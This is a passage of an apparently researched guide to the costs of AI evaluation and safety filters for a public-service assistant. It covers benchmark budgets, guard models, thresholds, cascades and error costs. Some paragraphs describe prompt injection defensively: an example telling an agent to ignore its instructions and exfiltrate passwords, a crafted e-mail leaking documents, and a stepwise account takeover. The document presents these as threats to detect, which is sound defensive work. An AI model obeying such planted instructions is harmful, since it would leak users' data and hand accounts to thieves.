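| Human labels | 600 responses × 2 people × 2 minutes = 40 hours | $1,200 |
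| Total before engineering | | $1,410 |

The labels make up 85% of this total. The generation figure covers only the model's output, and reading a 1,000-token system prompt could add up to $60. Engineering costs more. If connecting each benchmark to the harness and checking its settings takes one working day, six benchmarks take 48 hours and cost $1,440, though the body can reuse most of that work in later runs.

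Cutting the samples from five to one would save $168, less than the cost of six hours of labelling, so the body has little reason to use fewer prompts or samples for a chat assistant.

### What agent tests cost

Agents are much more expensive to test. One attempt at a task can take dozens of steps, and at each step the model has to read a growing record of the earlier ones. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, and used about 115,000 tokens on average. By comparison, generating a response in the body's chat test costs a twentieth of a cent.

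Evaluation costs can vary greatly with the choice of benchmark and scaffold. An average run cost $13 on ScienceAgentBench and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. On the same test, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577, while another cost $171 and was two percentage points more accurate. Paying for more reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy, which stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons.

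Most of that $40,000 paid for only one run of each combination. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. Single runs can be misleading. The article cites results from τ-bench, a customer-service test, in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Similarly, an agent that avoids a harmful action once may not avoid it every time.

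Figures published in 2026 show a similar spread.

| Test | One evaluation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 39 hacking challenges, three attempts each | $37–$95 |
| GAIA | 165 tasks for a general assistant | $122–$1,305 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 coding problems | $715–$935 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 coding problems | $641–$2,270 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | About $9,500 |

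The PaperBench figure comes from Hugging Face. The three middle rows come from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which took them from a public leaderboard in June, and each range covers three leading models. The Cybench figures come from *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), which stopped any attempt that reached $2.10. The range leaves out two models that refused nearly every challenge. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost only $1.55 because it refused 106 of 117 attempts, so a very low cost can mean that the test measured very little.

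Kassianik and colleagues also tested agents on defensive investigations. For those tests, they included the price of paid tools, such as $1.29 to buy a domain's ownership history. Their totals still exclude servers, storage and the time people spent reviewing the results. Anyone budgeting from published costs needs to check for such omissions.

A spending cap makes the maximum bill predictable and comparisons fairer. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, says it typically reports evaluations by comparing agents' scores at the same expenditure. But a cap can also make an agent look safer than it is by ending an attempt before the agent reaches the harmful step.

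### Why bills can rise while prices fall

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running three benchmarks, in science, mathematics and coding, between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year, while the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of three to 18 a year. Averaged over all the models in their data, the cost of running the benchmarks stayed level or rose.

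Both trends are possible because the best model keeps changing. Suppose last year's best model cost $100 to test. Testing a model of the same quality now costs $20, or 80% less, because of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and competition between providers. This year's best model is larger and writes much longer chains of reasoning, so it costs 20 times as much to test as the $20 model. That comes to $400, four times what it cost to test the best model last year.

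The estimate for coding is less certain than those for science and mathematics. It rests on only 13 price points, and its 90% confidence interval ranges from a price increase to a 32-fold annual fall.

The body can benefit from falling prices if it keeps using a model that is good enough for its residents. Researchers who study the most advanced models must pay rising prices. Neither trend makes human labelling cheaper.

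### Testing with fewer items

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. A task that every agent passes doesn't help rank them. In item response theory, the information from a task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.05 at 95%, so the easier task provides about a fifth as much information.

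On seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. For the six with cost data, it would save about $447 per agent at median prices, assuming costs fall in proportion to the number of tasks. The shortened tests ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full ones, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. Random selection was less reliable, with a correlation of 0.54 in the worst case.

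The shortened tests preserve rankings better than scores, so a deployer could learn which of two agents is better, but not reliably what either would score on the full benchmark. The method also needs full results from at least five to ten agents, and about 15 for a stable selection of tasks. A sudden improvement in agents can make the chosen tasks too easy. The method didn't work for SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, because only four of its 65 tasks had pass rates in the range the method requires.

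Savings can be much larger for tests made of single questions. Hugging Face describes a method that estimated scores on MMLU's 14,000 questions from 100 of them, with an error of about 2%. In another study, cutting computing by a factor of 100 to 200 left the ranking on HELM almost unchanged. Generation and judging cost the body only $210 in the example, so even a reduction that large would barely change its total bill.

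A shorter test that preserves rankings may still miss rare, severe failures. Suppose 19 of 20 models refuse a request about self-harm, and one describes a method. Ndzomga's rule would remove the request because its pass rate is 95%. The ranking might hardly change, but the test would lose what may be the only evidence against the dangerous model.

Testing on a random subset also makes rare failures easier to miss. If a model fails severely on one in 1,000 randomly chosen requests, a test of 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, and a test of 300 has a 26% chance. It takes about 3,000 independent requests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The body should therefore keep all its prompts about severe harms, whatever else it removes.

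### Stopping attempts early

Shi and colleagues keep every task but end an attempt when its outcome looks clear. They describe a coding agent that made its only change, the correct one, at step 23 and then tested it for another 22 steps. Failure can also become obvious early, for example when an agent keeps making the same edit and getting the same error.

EarlyEval uses two small classifiers trained on recorded attempts by other agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure. Both classifiers assess the attempt after every step taken by the agent being evaluated. If either classifier's confidence is high enough, EarlyEval stops the agent and records the predicted result.

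On SWE-bench Verified, this method stopped about 35% of attempts and predicted 95% of those outcomes correctly. It saved 26% of the steps and about a third of the tokens the models read. Agents' scores changed by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and the ranking of 16 agents had a correlation of 0.991 with the original. The correlation was at least 0.959 on two other benchmarks.

A lower confidence threshold saves more steps but causes more mistakes. On SWE-bench Verified, the lowest setting removed 63% of the steps and changed scores by an average of 4.1 points. Predictions of success were also poor for unfamiliar scaffolds. On TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks, only 69% of these predictions were correct at the recommended setting.

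EarlyEval predicts whether an agent will complete its task, not whether it will do harm. An agent could finish the job at step 23 and leak a password at step 40. The body running a safety test should therefore let apparently successful attempts continue. It can stop an attempt after a harmful action if the test only records whether any harm occurred.

### Shared results, smaller judges and staged testing

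Developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay to run the same benchmark on the same model. If the first group to run it published every response and verdict in a shared format, the others could spend their money on new tests. The methods from Ndzomga and from Shi and colleagues depend on such records because they need the results of earlier agents. A Hugging Face article claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined, but it shows no calculation. The article also promotes the EvalEval Coalition's own format for sharing results.

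For the body, published results can save money on the shortlist but not on its own tests.

Smaller judges can save a lot of money when the answers are long. On PaperBench, grading one paper costs $66 with the small model o3-mini and would cost about $830 with the larger o1, a difference of more than $15,000 for all 20 papers. A cheaper judge needs the same check against human labels as any other. In the chat example, using one judge instead of three saves only $120, but it may reduce accuracy very little, since panels often do no better than their best member.

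In staged testing, every candidate model gets a short test and only the best ones get the full test. Flash-HELM, a cheaper procedure for HELM, works this way. The body would save mainly on human labelling, which would cost $6,000 for full tests of five models and $2,400 for two. However, a good model may do badly on the short test by chance. With 200 prompts per model and failure rates near 10%, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 6 percentage points, so the body shouldn't reject a model for a smaller gap.

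### Who can't afford to test

A small organisation can afford to test a chat assistant thoroughly, but many independent researchers can't afford to test advanced agents. Three PaperBench runs on each of six models would cost about $171,000. Hugging Face writes that academic groups, AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. Gundlach and colleagues see high costs as one reason for the rise of private testing firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only part of their data.

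Some tests also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require buying information about unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Outside testers also told Axios that they sometimes get only days to examine a model before its release, through a shared connection that limits how much they can use it.

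Many evaluators rely on help from the companies whose models they test. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used $400,000 in tokens, paid for with OpenAI's credits. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its work with AI companies, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. Kapoor and colleagues also received credits from OpenAI, along with money from foundations. A company can withdraw such help, though accepting it doesn't make the results wrong. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side".

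In September 2026, six American technology companies promised to work with independent evaluators, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators. California has passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028, but certification doesn't cover the cost of the tokens that evaluations use.

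Shared computing would help most with open-weight models, which evaluators could install themselves on a university's or government's machines. For a closed model, evaluators would still have to buy access from its developer. Public grants could pay for that access, and for labelling, without making evaluators dependent on the company they are testing. However, some of the money would go to the developers, and evaluators would depend on a government's priorities instead. Britain already supports evaluation with public money through its AI Security Institute. A funder could also require evaluators to publish individual results whenever that is safe, so that others don't have to pay for the same run.

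### A testing plan for $3,000

The body can choose a model and test it thoroughly for about $3,000, using the same prices and wages as before.

| Step | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | Spend four hours choosing four models from published results | $120 |
| Set up and pilot | Connect six tests to the harness, run 20 prompts from each in both languages, and read every response (24 hours) | $720 |
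| Screen | Run 200 prompts per test in both languages on all four models, with one sample and one judge | $15 |
| Full test | Run every prompt on the best two models, with five samples and one judge | $180 |
| Check the judge | Have two people label 300 responses from each of the two models | $1,200 |
| Look for severe failures | Read 450 responses to the most dangerous prompts (15 hours) | $450 |
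| Reserve | Repeat runs that went wrong | $315 |

The set-up time is realistic only if the harness already includes most of the tests. The pilot should come before any large run because mistakes are cheaper to find then. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for one scaffold's runs when they discovered that it contained examples from the benchmark, and they had to discard the results.

The screening stage should include every prompt about severe harm, which adds very little to the cost. If money runs short, the body should first limit the full test to one model, which saves $690, and only then reduce the labelling for that model.

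The plan doesn't include writing the body's own 1,200 messages. At five minutes each, that would take 100 hours and cost another $3,000, not including labeling. The body can spread this cost over several years, because each renewal replaces only 150 messages.

If the assistant later becomes an agent, the body can cap spending on each attempt before it starts. With 50 tasks, three attempts at each and a cap of $2 per attempt, the model and any paid tools can't cost more than $300 in total. Staff time to build the imitation benefit systems would be extra, and would probably cost more than that.

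## Deploying safety filters at an affordable cost

The public-service body tests its assistant a few times a year, but a filter has to run on every message a resident sends, and again on every answer if it also checks those. Computing usually costs less than the filter's mistakes, because staff have to review what it flags and residents it wrongly turns away have to find help elsewhere.

### Five kinds of filter

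Rules match fixed words or patterns. A rule that masks nine-digit numbers needs no AI, and staff can see at once why it made a mistake. But rules don't account for context. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes how people in the English town of Scunthorpe couldn't sign up for AOL in 1996 because a profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name.

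Small classifiers learn from labelled examples and return a score. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 has 0.3 billion parameters and checks only for jailbreaks and prompt injection. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces another classifier of that size and reports that a check takes 26 milliseconds (ms), up to 16.6 times faster than with larger guards that generate text.

A third kind of filter is a language model that writes a short verdict, such as "unsafe" and a category code. Llama Guard works this way, and so does *PolyGuard*, which covers 17 languages. PolyGuard also reports whether an answer is a refusal, so it could help the body count how often its assistant refuses residents' requests.

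Reasoning models take a written policy along with the message, write out an analysis and then give a verdict. Staff can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes. The smaller has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion at a time, according to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. TechInformed, citing the model card, reports that it fits on a GPU (graphics processor) with 16 gigabytes of memory.

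The newest filters also take a written policy but return only scores. PolicyLM-1.7B, from the moderation company Musubi, scores several policy categories at once. Mistral's Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, returns a probability for one yes-or-no question per call and also accepts images.

| Kind | Example | Time per check | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A pattern for tax numbers | Under 1 ms | Any that staff can write rules for | None needed |
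| Small classifier | Llama Prompt Guard 2 (0.3 billion parameters) | Tens of milliseconds | 8, including Portuguese | Meta's own |
| Short verdict | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 29–63 ms | 8, including Portuguese | Meta's own |
| Reasoning over a policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (21 billion) | Seconds | OpenAI tested Portuguese only in chat | Apache 2.0 |
| Policy scores in one pass | PolicyLM (1.7 billion) | Fast enough for live chat, say its makers | An earlier version works best in English | Open |

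The times come from different machines, so they are only a rough guide. Apache 2.0 allows anyone to use, change and deploy a model, but other licences need checking more closely. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*, a guard whose written reasoning users can switch on or off, is covered by both NVIDIA's own licence and Google's terms for its Gemma models.

### Why a written analysis takes so long

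A language model can process a whole message in one forward pass, a single run through the layers of its network. Writing takes another pass for each token, and each pass can't start until the previous one finishes, so a 300-token analysis needs about 300 passes in a row.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, compares the two approaches within the same model. Its four guards, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, look for threats to agents, such as prompt injection and attempts to steal passwords. In one mode, the guard writes an analysis and lists the risks it finds. In the other, it stops after processing the message, and five small networks, called classification heads, take the list of numbers the model has computed at the last token. Each head returns a probability for one kind of risk. Ant Group trained the heads separately and left the rest of the model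 unchanged, so developers can cover a new risk by training one more head.

On one A100 GPU, the heads produced a verdict in 45 to 57 ms, while a written analysis took 3.6 to 7.2 seconds. The heads add almost no time, since a check on the smallest model took only 54 ms even with 50,000 heads instead of five.

The faster mode was nearly as good as the written analysis at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, with an F1 of 96.4 compared with 97.0 for the largest model. It was worse at naming the kinds of risk, with an average F1 of 87.4 compared with 91.5.

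The explanation is the larger loss. In one of the paper's examples, a message tells an agent to ignore its instructions, read a file of passwords and send the contents to an outside address. The written analysis quotes the suspicious phrases, connects each with a risk definition and explains why two other categories don't apply. The heads return 99.83% for prompt injection, 97.45% for stealing information and 98.92% for dangerous operations. These scores don't identify the phrase responsible, and the paper gives only a likely reason for them. If a resident appeals a refusal, staff will know the category but will have to work out the reason themselves.

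A written explanation doesn't prove how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. Staff can use the explanation to find the relevant passage, but should then check that passage against the policy.

Guards that generate short verdicts avoid most of the delay. In *RealGuard*'s (2026) tests, Llama Guard 3 generated about three tokens and took 29 ms, while Roblox Guard generated about 54 and took 244 ms. RealGuard's model reasons in its internal states instead of in words. At 8 billion parameters, it took 57 ms, compared with 792 ms for an earlier reasoning guard, and its F1 on requests was almost two points higher. These figures are the developers' own, but they suggest that a guard can benefit from reasoning without writing it all down.

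### Getting a filter to apply the body's policy

Filters that accept a written policy suit the body because no standard harm category covers payment demands in the tax office's name. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and borderline examples. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best. Words such as "generally" make mistakes more likely, and adding more policies to the same prompt slightly lowers accuracy.

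A model can seem to follow a policy when it is only applying what it learned in training. Ponak points out in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that such a model will score well until the user's rules differ from its built-in judgement. The body can check for this by reversing a rule. If the policy first allows questions about penalties for benefit fraud and then forbids them, the model's verdicts on those questions should change.

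This test is especially important for small models. According to Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, a page on the earlier version of PolicyLM, that model bases its decisions mostly on the message and doesn't reliably respond to edits to a single clause of the policy. Staff who change one sentence of the policy would therefore have to rerun their tests to check that the filter's behavior has changed too.

### What the published tests show

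Most comparisons of open filters come from developers of competing filters. The SingGuard paper says its results may be inflated because the same team wrote the risk categories, the training data and two of the three benchmarks. On the third, adapted from other researchers' benchmarks, the largest SingGuard model's F1 fell to 91.3, still ahead of the best competitor's 84.7.

Judging by its precision and recall on that third benchmark, the largest SingGuard model flagged about a third of the harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged about half of them, but only about 2% of those on one of Ant Group's own benchmarks. Llama Guard's makers designed it to detect harmful content rather than attacks on agents, which may explain part of the difference. A filter's false-positive rate also depends on the set of messages used to test it.

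*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), another paper by a competitor, tested fifteen guards under the same conditions. On its three robustness tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 1% to 8% of harmless items and missed 38% to 66% of harmful ones. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested six unmodified guards on three sets of jailbreaks and concluded that they are unreliable across tasks without adaptation.

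Results for gpt-oss-safeguard are harder to interpret because testers have to supply the policy. *AprielGuard* used its own policy and harm categories, since OpenAI provides no default, so another team could legitimately get a different score. OpenAI's own test was strict, counting an answer as correct only if the model judged a message correctly under all of several policies. The smaller model did this 43.6% of the time and the larger one 46.3%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

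The announcement of PolicyLM-1.7B gives no accuracy figures. The best independent evidence on similar filters comes from *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026). It tested two other models, Jev and Laya, which also accept written rules and return scores or choices without writing text. Jev was competitive with specialised systems on five benchmarks, and it usually improved when given similar past cases with their decisions. Given such cases, Laya often flagged more or fewer messages without getting better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. The body could save its own reviewed decisions for this purpose, but should check that they help.

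General-purpose open-weight models are another option. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave several of them a written policy and found that most set-ups did better on random posts than the moderation service that the social network Bluesky had deployed. Detailed rules improved every model's F1 score.

### What hosting costs

One GPU at an illustrative $2 an hour costs $1,440 for a 30-day month, however many requests it checks. That works out to $1.44 per thousand requests at one million requests a month, and $144 per thousand at ten thousand requests a month.

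Most of this money pays for hours when the GPU is idle. At 57 ms each, a million checks take about 16 hours of GPU time, worth $32. The body could therefore check answers as well as requests on the same machine and still leave it idle most of the time. A million written analyses, at five seconds each, would take about 1,390 hours if the GPU handled them one at a time, and a month has only 720. GPUs can process several messages together, so one might still be enough, but residents would wait longer at busy times.

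A service with ten thousand requests a month gets one about every four minutes, so it has little need for a GPU dedicated to filtering. A small classifier can run on the web server's CPU, and Ponak notes that even Shieldstral can run on a CPU when traffic is light. If the service already rents a GPU for the assistant, the filter may fit in its spare memory.

Paying a company for each check avoids paying for idle hardware, but powerful models are expensive. In the Bluesky study, running one commercial model over the benchmark cost $17 to $63, depending on the set-up. Mazzoni and Failla count about 3,700 posts in that benchmark, so a million similar posts would cost roughly $4,600 to $17,000. Those posts included images, so text alone should cost less. The body would also have to send residents' messages to an outside company.

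### What errors cost

Suppose 0.5% of the million monthly requests are harmful, and the filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

- Of the 5,000 harmful requests, it catches 4,500 and misses 500.
- Of the 995,000 harmless requests, it flags 19,900.
- Only 4,500 of its 24,400 flags are right, so its precision is 18%.

A second model could check the flagged messages. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and rejects 90% of the false ones, 4,275 true flags and 1,990 false ones remain. Precision rises to 68%, but recall falls to 85.5% because the second model lets through 225 harmful requests that the first had caught.

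The staff costs below use the testing plan's wage of $30 an hour. Reviewing a flag takes two minutes, so it costs $1. Of the residents who are wrongly refused, one in 20 appeals, and each appeal takes ten minutes.

| Monthly cost | One filter | Two filters |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | $1,440 | $1,440 |
| Updates and tests (10 or 15 hours) | $300 | $450 |
| Review of every flag | $24,400 | $6,265 |
| Appeals | $4,975 | $500 |
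| Total | $31,115 | $8,655 |

Connecting the filter to the assistant, the logs and the review console might take another 80 hours, a one-time cost of $2,400. The second model adds nothing to the GPU bill if both models fit in the same machine's memory, since 24,400 analyses at five seconds each take only 34 hours.

With one filter, hosting makes up less than 5% of the total cost. Lowering the false-positive rate from 2% to 1% would save about $12,400 a month in reviews and appeals, more than eight times the GPU's rent. The body can also save money by reviewing only a sample of the flags, but then more mistakes would go unnoticed and residents would bear the consequences.

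A filter's F1 score can improve even as the filter refuses many more harmless requests. When Ant Group added its classification heads to Llama Guard 3, F1 on one of its benchmarks rose from 68 to 85 and recall from 53% to 94%. The published figures imply that the false-positive rate also rose, from about 2% to 23%. F1 still improved because almost half the benchmark's messages are harmful, so the gain in recall outweighed the extra false positives. If residents' messages were just as hard to classify, the modified filter would refuse nearly 230,000 harmless requests a month.

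Small tests also leave error rates uncertain. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports reducing the false-positive rate from 35.71% to 0.42%, which is one mistake in 238 harmless messages. With so few messages, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%. At the body's traffic, the filter would wrongly refuse about 4,200 messages a month at the reported rate and 23,000 at the higher one.

### Thresholds, cascades and escalation

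In October 2026, Ponak and colleagues announced PolicyLM-1.7B together with a guide by ROOST and Musubi, *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*. The guide's first part compares models by accuracy on the user's own policy, cost at the user's scale, speed, and how easily they adapt when the policy changes. The second part covers routing, or deciding which model or person handles each message.

Routing starts with choosing a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless messages. The right value depends on the model, and 0.5 is often a poor choice. For custom policies, PolicyLM-1B comes with a balanced threshold of 0.115 and a higher one of 0.435 for users who want fewer false alarms; at 0.5, it would miss too much harm. The body should choose its own threshold using its calibration messages, and can set different ones for different harms, because missing a threat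 of self-harm is worse than missing an insult.

In a cascade, a small, fast model handles the easy messages and passes the rest to a slower, more accurate one. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm. Small classifiers with high recall flag messages on those subjects, and an internal reasoning model then checks them against the detailed policy. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

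The second model never sees harmful messages that the first one clears as safe, so the first needs a low threshold for flagging messages. Suppose the body lowers it until recall is 97% and the false-positive rate is 6%. The second model, with the same accuracy as before, now receives 64,550 messages. The cascade catches 4,608 harmful requests, 333 more than before, and refuses 5,970 harmless ones, 3,980 more than before. Whether catching the extra harmful requests justifies the extra refusals depends on how serious the harm is.

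A cascade can also use two thresholds, so that the filter allows messages with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends only those in between to the second model. *SafeRoute*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, proposes deciding which messages are hard for the small model and sending only those to the large one, since most need no second check.

Some messages should go to a person. The user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard recommends sending ambiguous cases to manual review, particularly because of regional and language differences. In a live chat, a resident can't wait for a reviewer, so the assistant needs a safe response in the meantime, such as giving the office's telephone number. Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev's confidence could help choose cases for review in several settings, although a stated confidence of 80% didn't always mean it was right 80% of the time. Laya's confidence was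 less useful for finding errors.

### When one model is enough

A second model is worth adding only if it corrects the first one's mistakes, and models often share errors. The harmless messages it receives are ones the first filter wrongly flagged, so its error rate on ordinary messages doesn't predict how well it will do. *Exstill* (2026), which comes from a team that has built its own guards, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hardest set. If the body used gpt-oss-safeguard as its second model and it did equally badly on the false flags, about 18,000 of the 19,900 would remain. Precision would be 19% instead of 68%, and the body would still lose some true flags. A policy written for the body's own service might give a much better result, but the body would have to test it to find out.

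The choice also depends on traffic. With ten thousand requests a month and the original error rates, one filter produces 244 flags. Adding the second model would save $181 in reviews and about $45 in appeals, but cost $150 in extra updates and tests. One filter is the sensible choice at that volume, particularly for a small team.

Ponak warns that teams which combine classifiers have to encode the same policy more than once, and that the versions can become inconsistent. If a rule is enough, as with tax numbers, the body should use it instead of a model.

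### Unequal errors and changing traffic

A filter may refuse some residents much more often than others. Mazzoni and Failla cite research in which toxicity classifiers relied on words for social groups, gave text in dialect unfairly high toxicity scores and had trouble with replies that condemn abuse. A resident who quotes her landlord's insult and asks where to complain could trigger all of these faults.

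An average false-positive rate can hide differences between groups. If the rate is 2% for European Portuguese and 5% for Brazilian Portuguese, which one resident in ten uses, the overall rate is only 2.3%. The body would need about 600 harmless messages in each variety to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. It can add pairs of messages that differ only in a nationality, religion or other personal detail.

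Filters vary widely in how often they flag harmless messages that sound dangerous. On the set where gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%, different versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged between 72.7% and 82.2%, while the *Exstill* team's own guards flagged 7.2% and 14.9%. PolicyLM-1B's developers acknowledge that it also flags too many such prompts, and that a stricter threshold reduces the problem without removing it.

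Accuracy can also drift after launch. If the government introduces a benefit for people leaving violent partners, residents will start describing violence in ordinary applications. The share of messages that the filter flags would rise from its usual 2.4%, which staff could notice within days. Harmful messages that the filter misses do not show up in these statistics, so the body should also test the filter every month on a fixed set of known harmful messages. A new version of the model needs new thresholds. PolicyLM-1B's software checks that the weights match the file of thresholds, since mismatching them is a common mistake.

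### Why agents need more than a message filter

SingGuard-NSFA examines one request or response at a time. Ant Group acknowledges that the filter can't detect an agent whose goal shifts gradually over a conversation, or a failed tool call that causes others to fail. Its categories cover eight of the 17 agent threats listed by OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The other nine include weaknesses in the surrounding system and failures that spread between agents, neither of which a filter for single messages could find.

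Suppose the body's assistant becomes able to change residents' records. Someone asks it to update a postal address, then send a new password by post, then change the bank account for rent support. Each request is ordinary, as in the earlier example of the banking agent, but together they let a thief take over an account and collect the rent support.

The body could catch this sequence with a rule that blocks bank account changes for two weeks after an address change unless a staff member confirms them. For less predictable cases, Hugging Face's *RePolicy-4B* describes a guard that examines an agent's whole record of actions. The guard chooses the relevant policy from a library, retrieves its clauses and gives a reason based on them. It could also apply new policies that staff add to the library.

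Checking sequences of actions takes more computation because the record grows with each step. If an agent takes 30 steps and the guard rereads the whole record after each one, it processes 465 steps in total. The body can avoid most of this processing by checking only before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and changes to personal details. The software should hold each of these actions until the check is complete, because a warning after a payment comes too late to stop it.

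Filters for single messages remain useful in an agent, but they have to cover more than the resident's messages. A letter the resident uploads or a web page the agent opens may contain planted instructions. The SingGuard paper cites a case in which one crafted e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak sensitive documents. The body should therefore filter outside material before the agent uses it.

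### A rollout in eight steps

1. Write the policy and choose an action for each category. The filter might mask a tax number, refuse a jailbreak and give a helpline number in response to a threat of self-harm.
2. Start with rules and one small model. Run them on the calibration messages and record recall, the false-positive rate and the slowest response times, separately for each language and variety.
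3. Set the thresholds. Before looking at the results, decide how many harmless requests the service may refuse in a month. If no threshold meets both that limit and the required recall, try a second model.
4. Run the chosen set-up once on the held-out messages, including the checks for unequal treatment.
5. Let the filter score live traffic for a month without blocking anything. Staff should label a sample of its flags, and some messages that scored just below the threshold. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would on average contain only half a missed one, so it says little about recall.
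6. Turn on blocking for the most serious harms first, on 5% of conversations, and then extend it. Each refusal should state its general reason and tell the resident how to reach a person.
7. Decide what happens when the filter fails or takes too long. For ordinary questions, the assistant could show a standard page with contact details. An agent should take no action until the filter works again.
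8. Every month, compare the share of flagged messages, the appeals that residents win and the recall on known harmful messages with the previous month's figures. Keep the old model, policy and thresholds together, so that staff can restore all three if an update makes the results worse.

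## What openness does and does not do for trust

The public-service body now has test results, filter statistics and a way to undo a bad update. Residents, journalists and the officials who supervise the body saw none of this work, so they have to decide how far to believe the body about it. Telling them that the assistant runs on an open-weight model does little to help them decide.

### Four grounds for trust

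Suppose the body reports that the assistant answers 96% of questions about rent support correctly. A housing charity would have better reasons to trust that figure if it could do four things:

- inspect the questions, and perhaps notice that none of them are about tenants who share a flat
- reproduce the figure by running the same questions on the same system
- challenge wrong answers and get a reply
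- find out who is responsible when a wrong answer costs a resident a month's support

Different kinds of openness help with different items on this list.

| What is open | Inspecting | Reproducing | Challenging | Holding someone responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Specialists can study the model's internal workings | Anyone can rerun a test on the same model | Critics can run tests that the developer didn't choose | No help |
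| Code | Programmers can look for errors and hidden functions | Others can apply the same scoring rule | Anyone can propose a correction | The change history shows who altered what |
| Data | Readers can check the questions and labels | Others can use the same questions | Readers can dispute a label | The dataset card can name the makers |
| Test logs | Readers can see individual answers | Others can rescore the answers | Critics can point to a particular wrong verdict | The record shows who ran the test |
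| Governance | The public can see who decides and who pays | No help | Somebody has a duty to reply | A named organisation has to put things right |

Downloading a model's weights isn't enough to inspect them, because they are billions of numbers with no labels. François and colleagues give the example of Gemma Scope, a free set of tools from Google DeepMind that split a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. They expect such tools to help safety research in the long term, but the housing charity can't use them to check an answer about rent.

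Openness helps least with deciding who is responsible when a tool fails. Many open tools use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, both of which exclude any warranty, so the body usually can't claim against volunteers whose filter failed. For agents, the rules on liability are unclear even for commercial products. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that the industry needs agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its scope. The body should assume that it is accountable to residents for every component it installs.

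### What developers disclose

In 2024 the AI Alliance surveyed its member organisations and found that developers did not trust the existing safety benchmarks. Spisak, Greco and colleagues summarised the 110 responses. The top request was for better safety evaluations, followed by automated attack testing and better guardrails. Respondents rated the importance of safety at about 8 out of 10, although two-thirds had not come across a use that was too risky to deploy.

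The survey reached only members of a group that promotes open AI, and most respondents were in the United States. About half the respondents worked for enterprises, which made up 19% of the membership, so the sample doesn't represent the Alliance well either. The survey also isn't independent confirmation of the Columbia Convening's complaints, because François and colleagues cite the survey post as a source for their list of obstacles, and Joe Spisak of Meta contributed to both documents.

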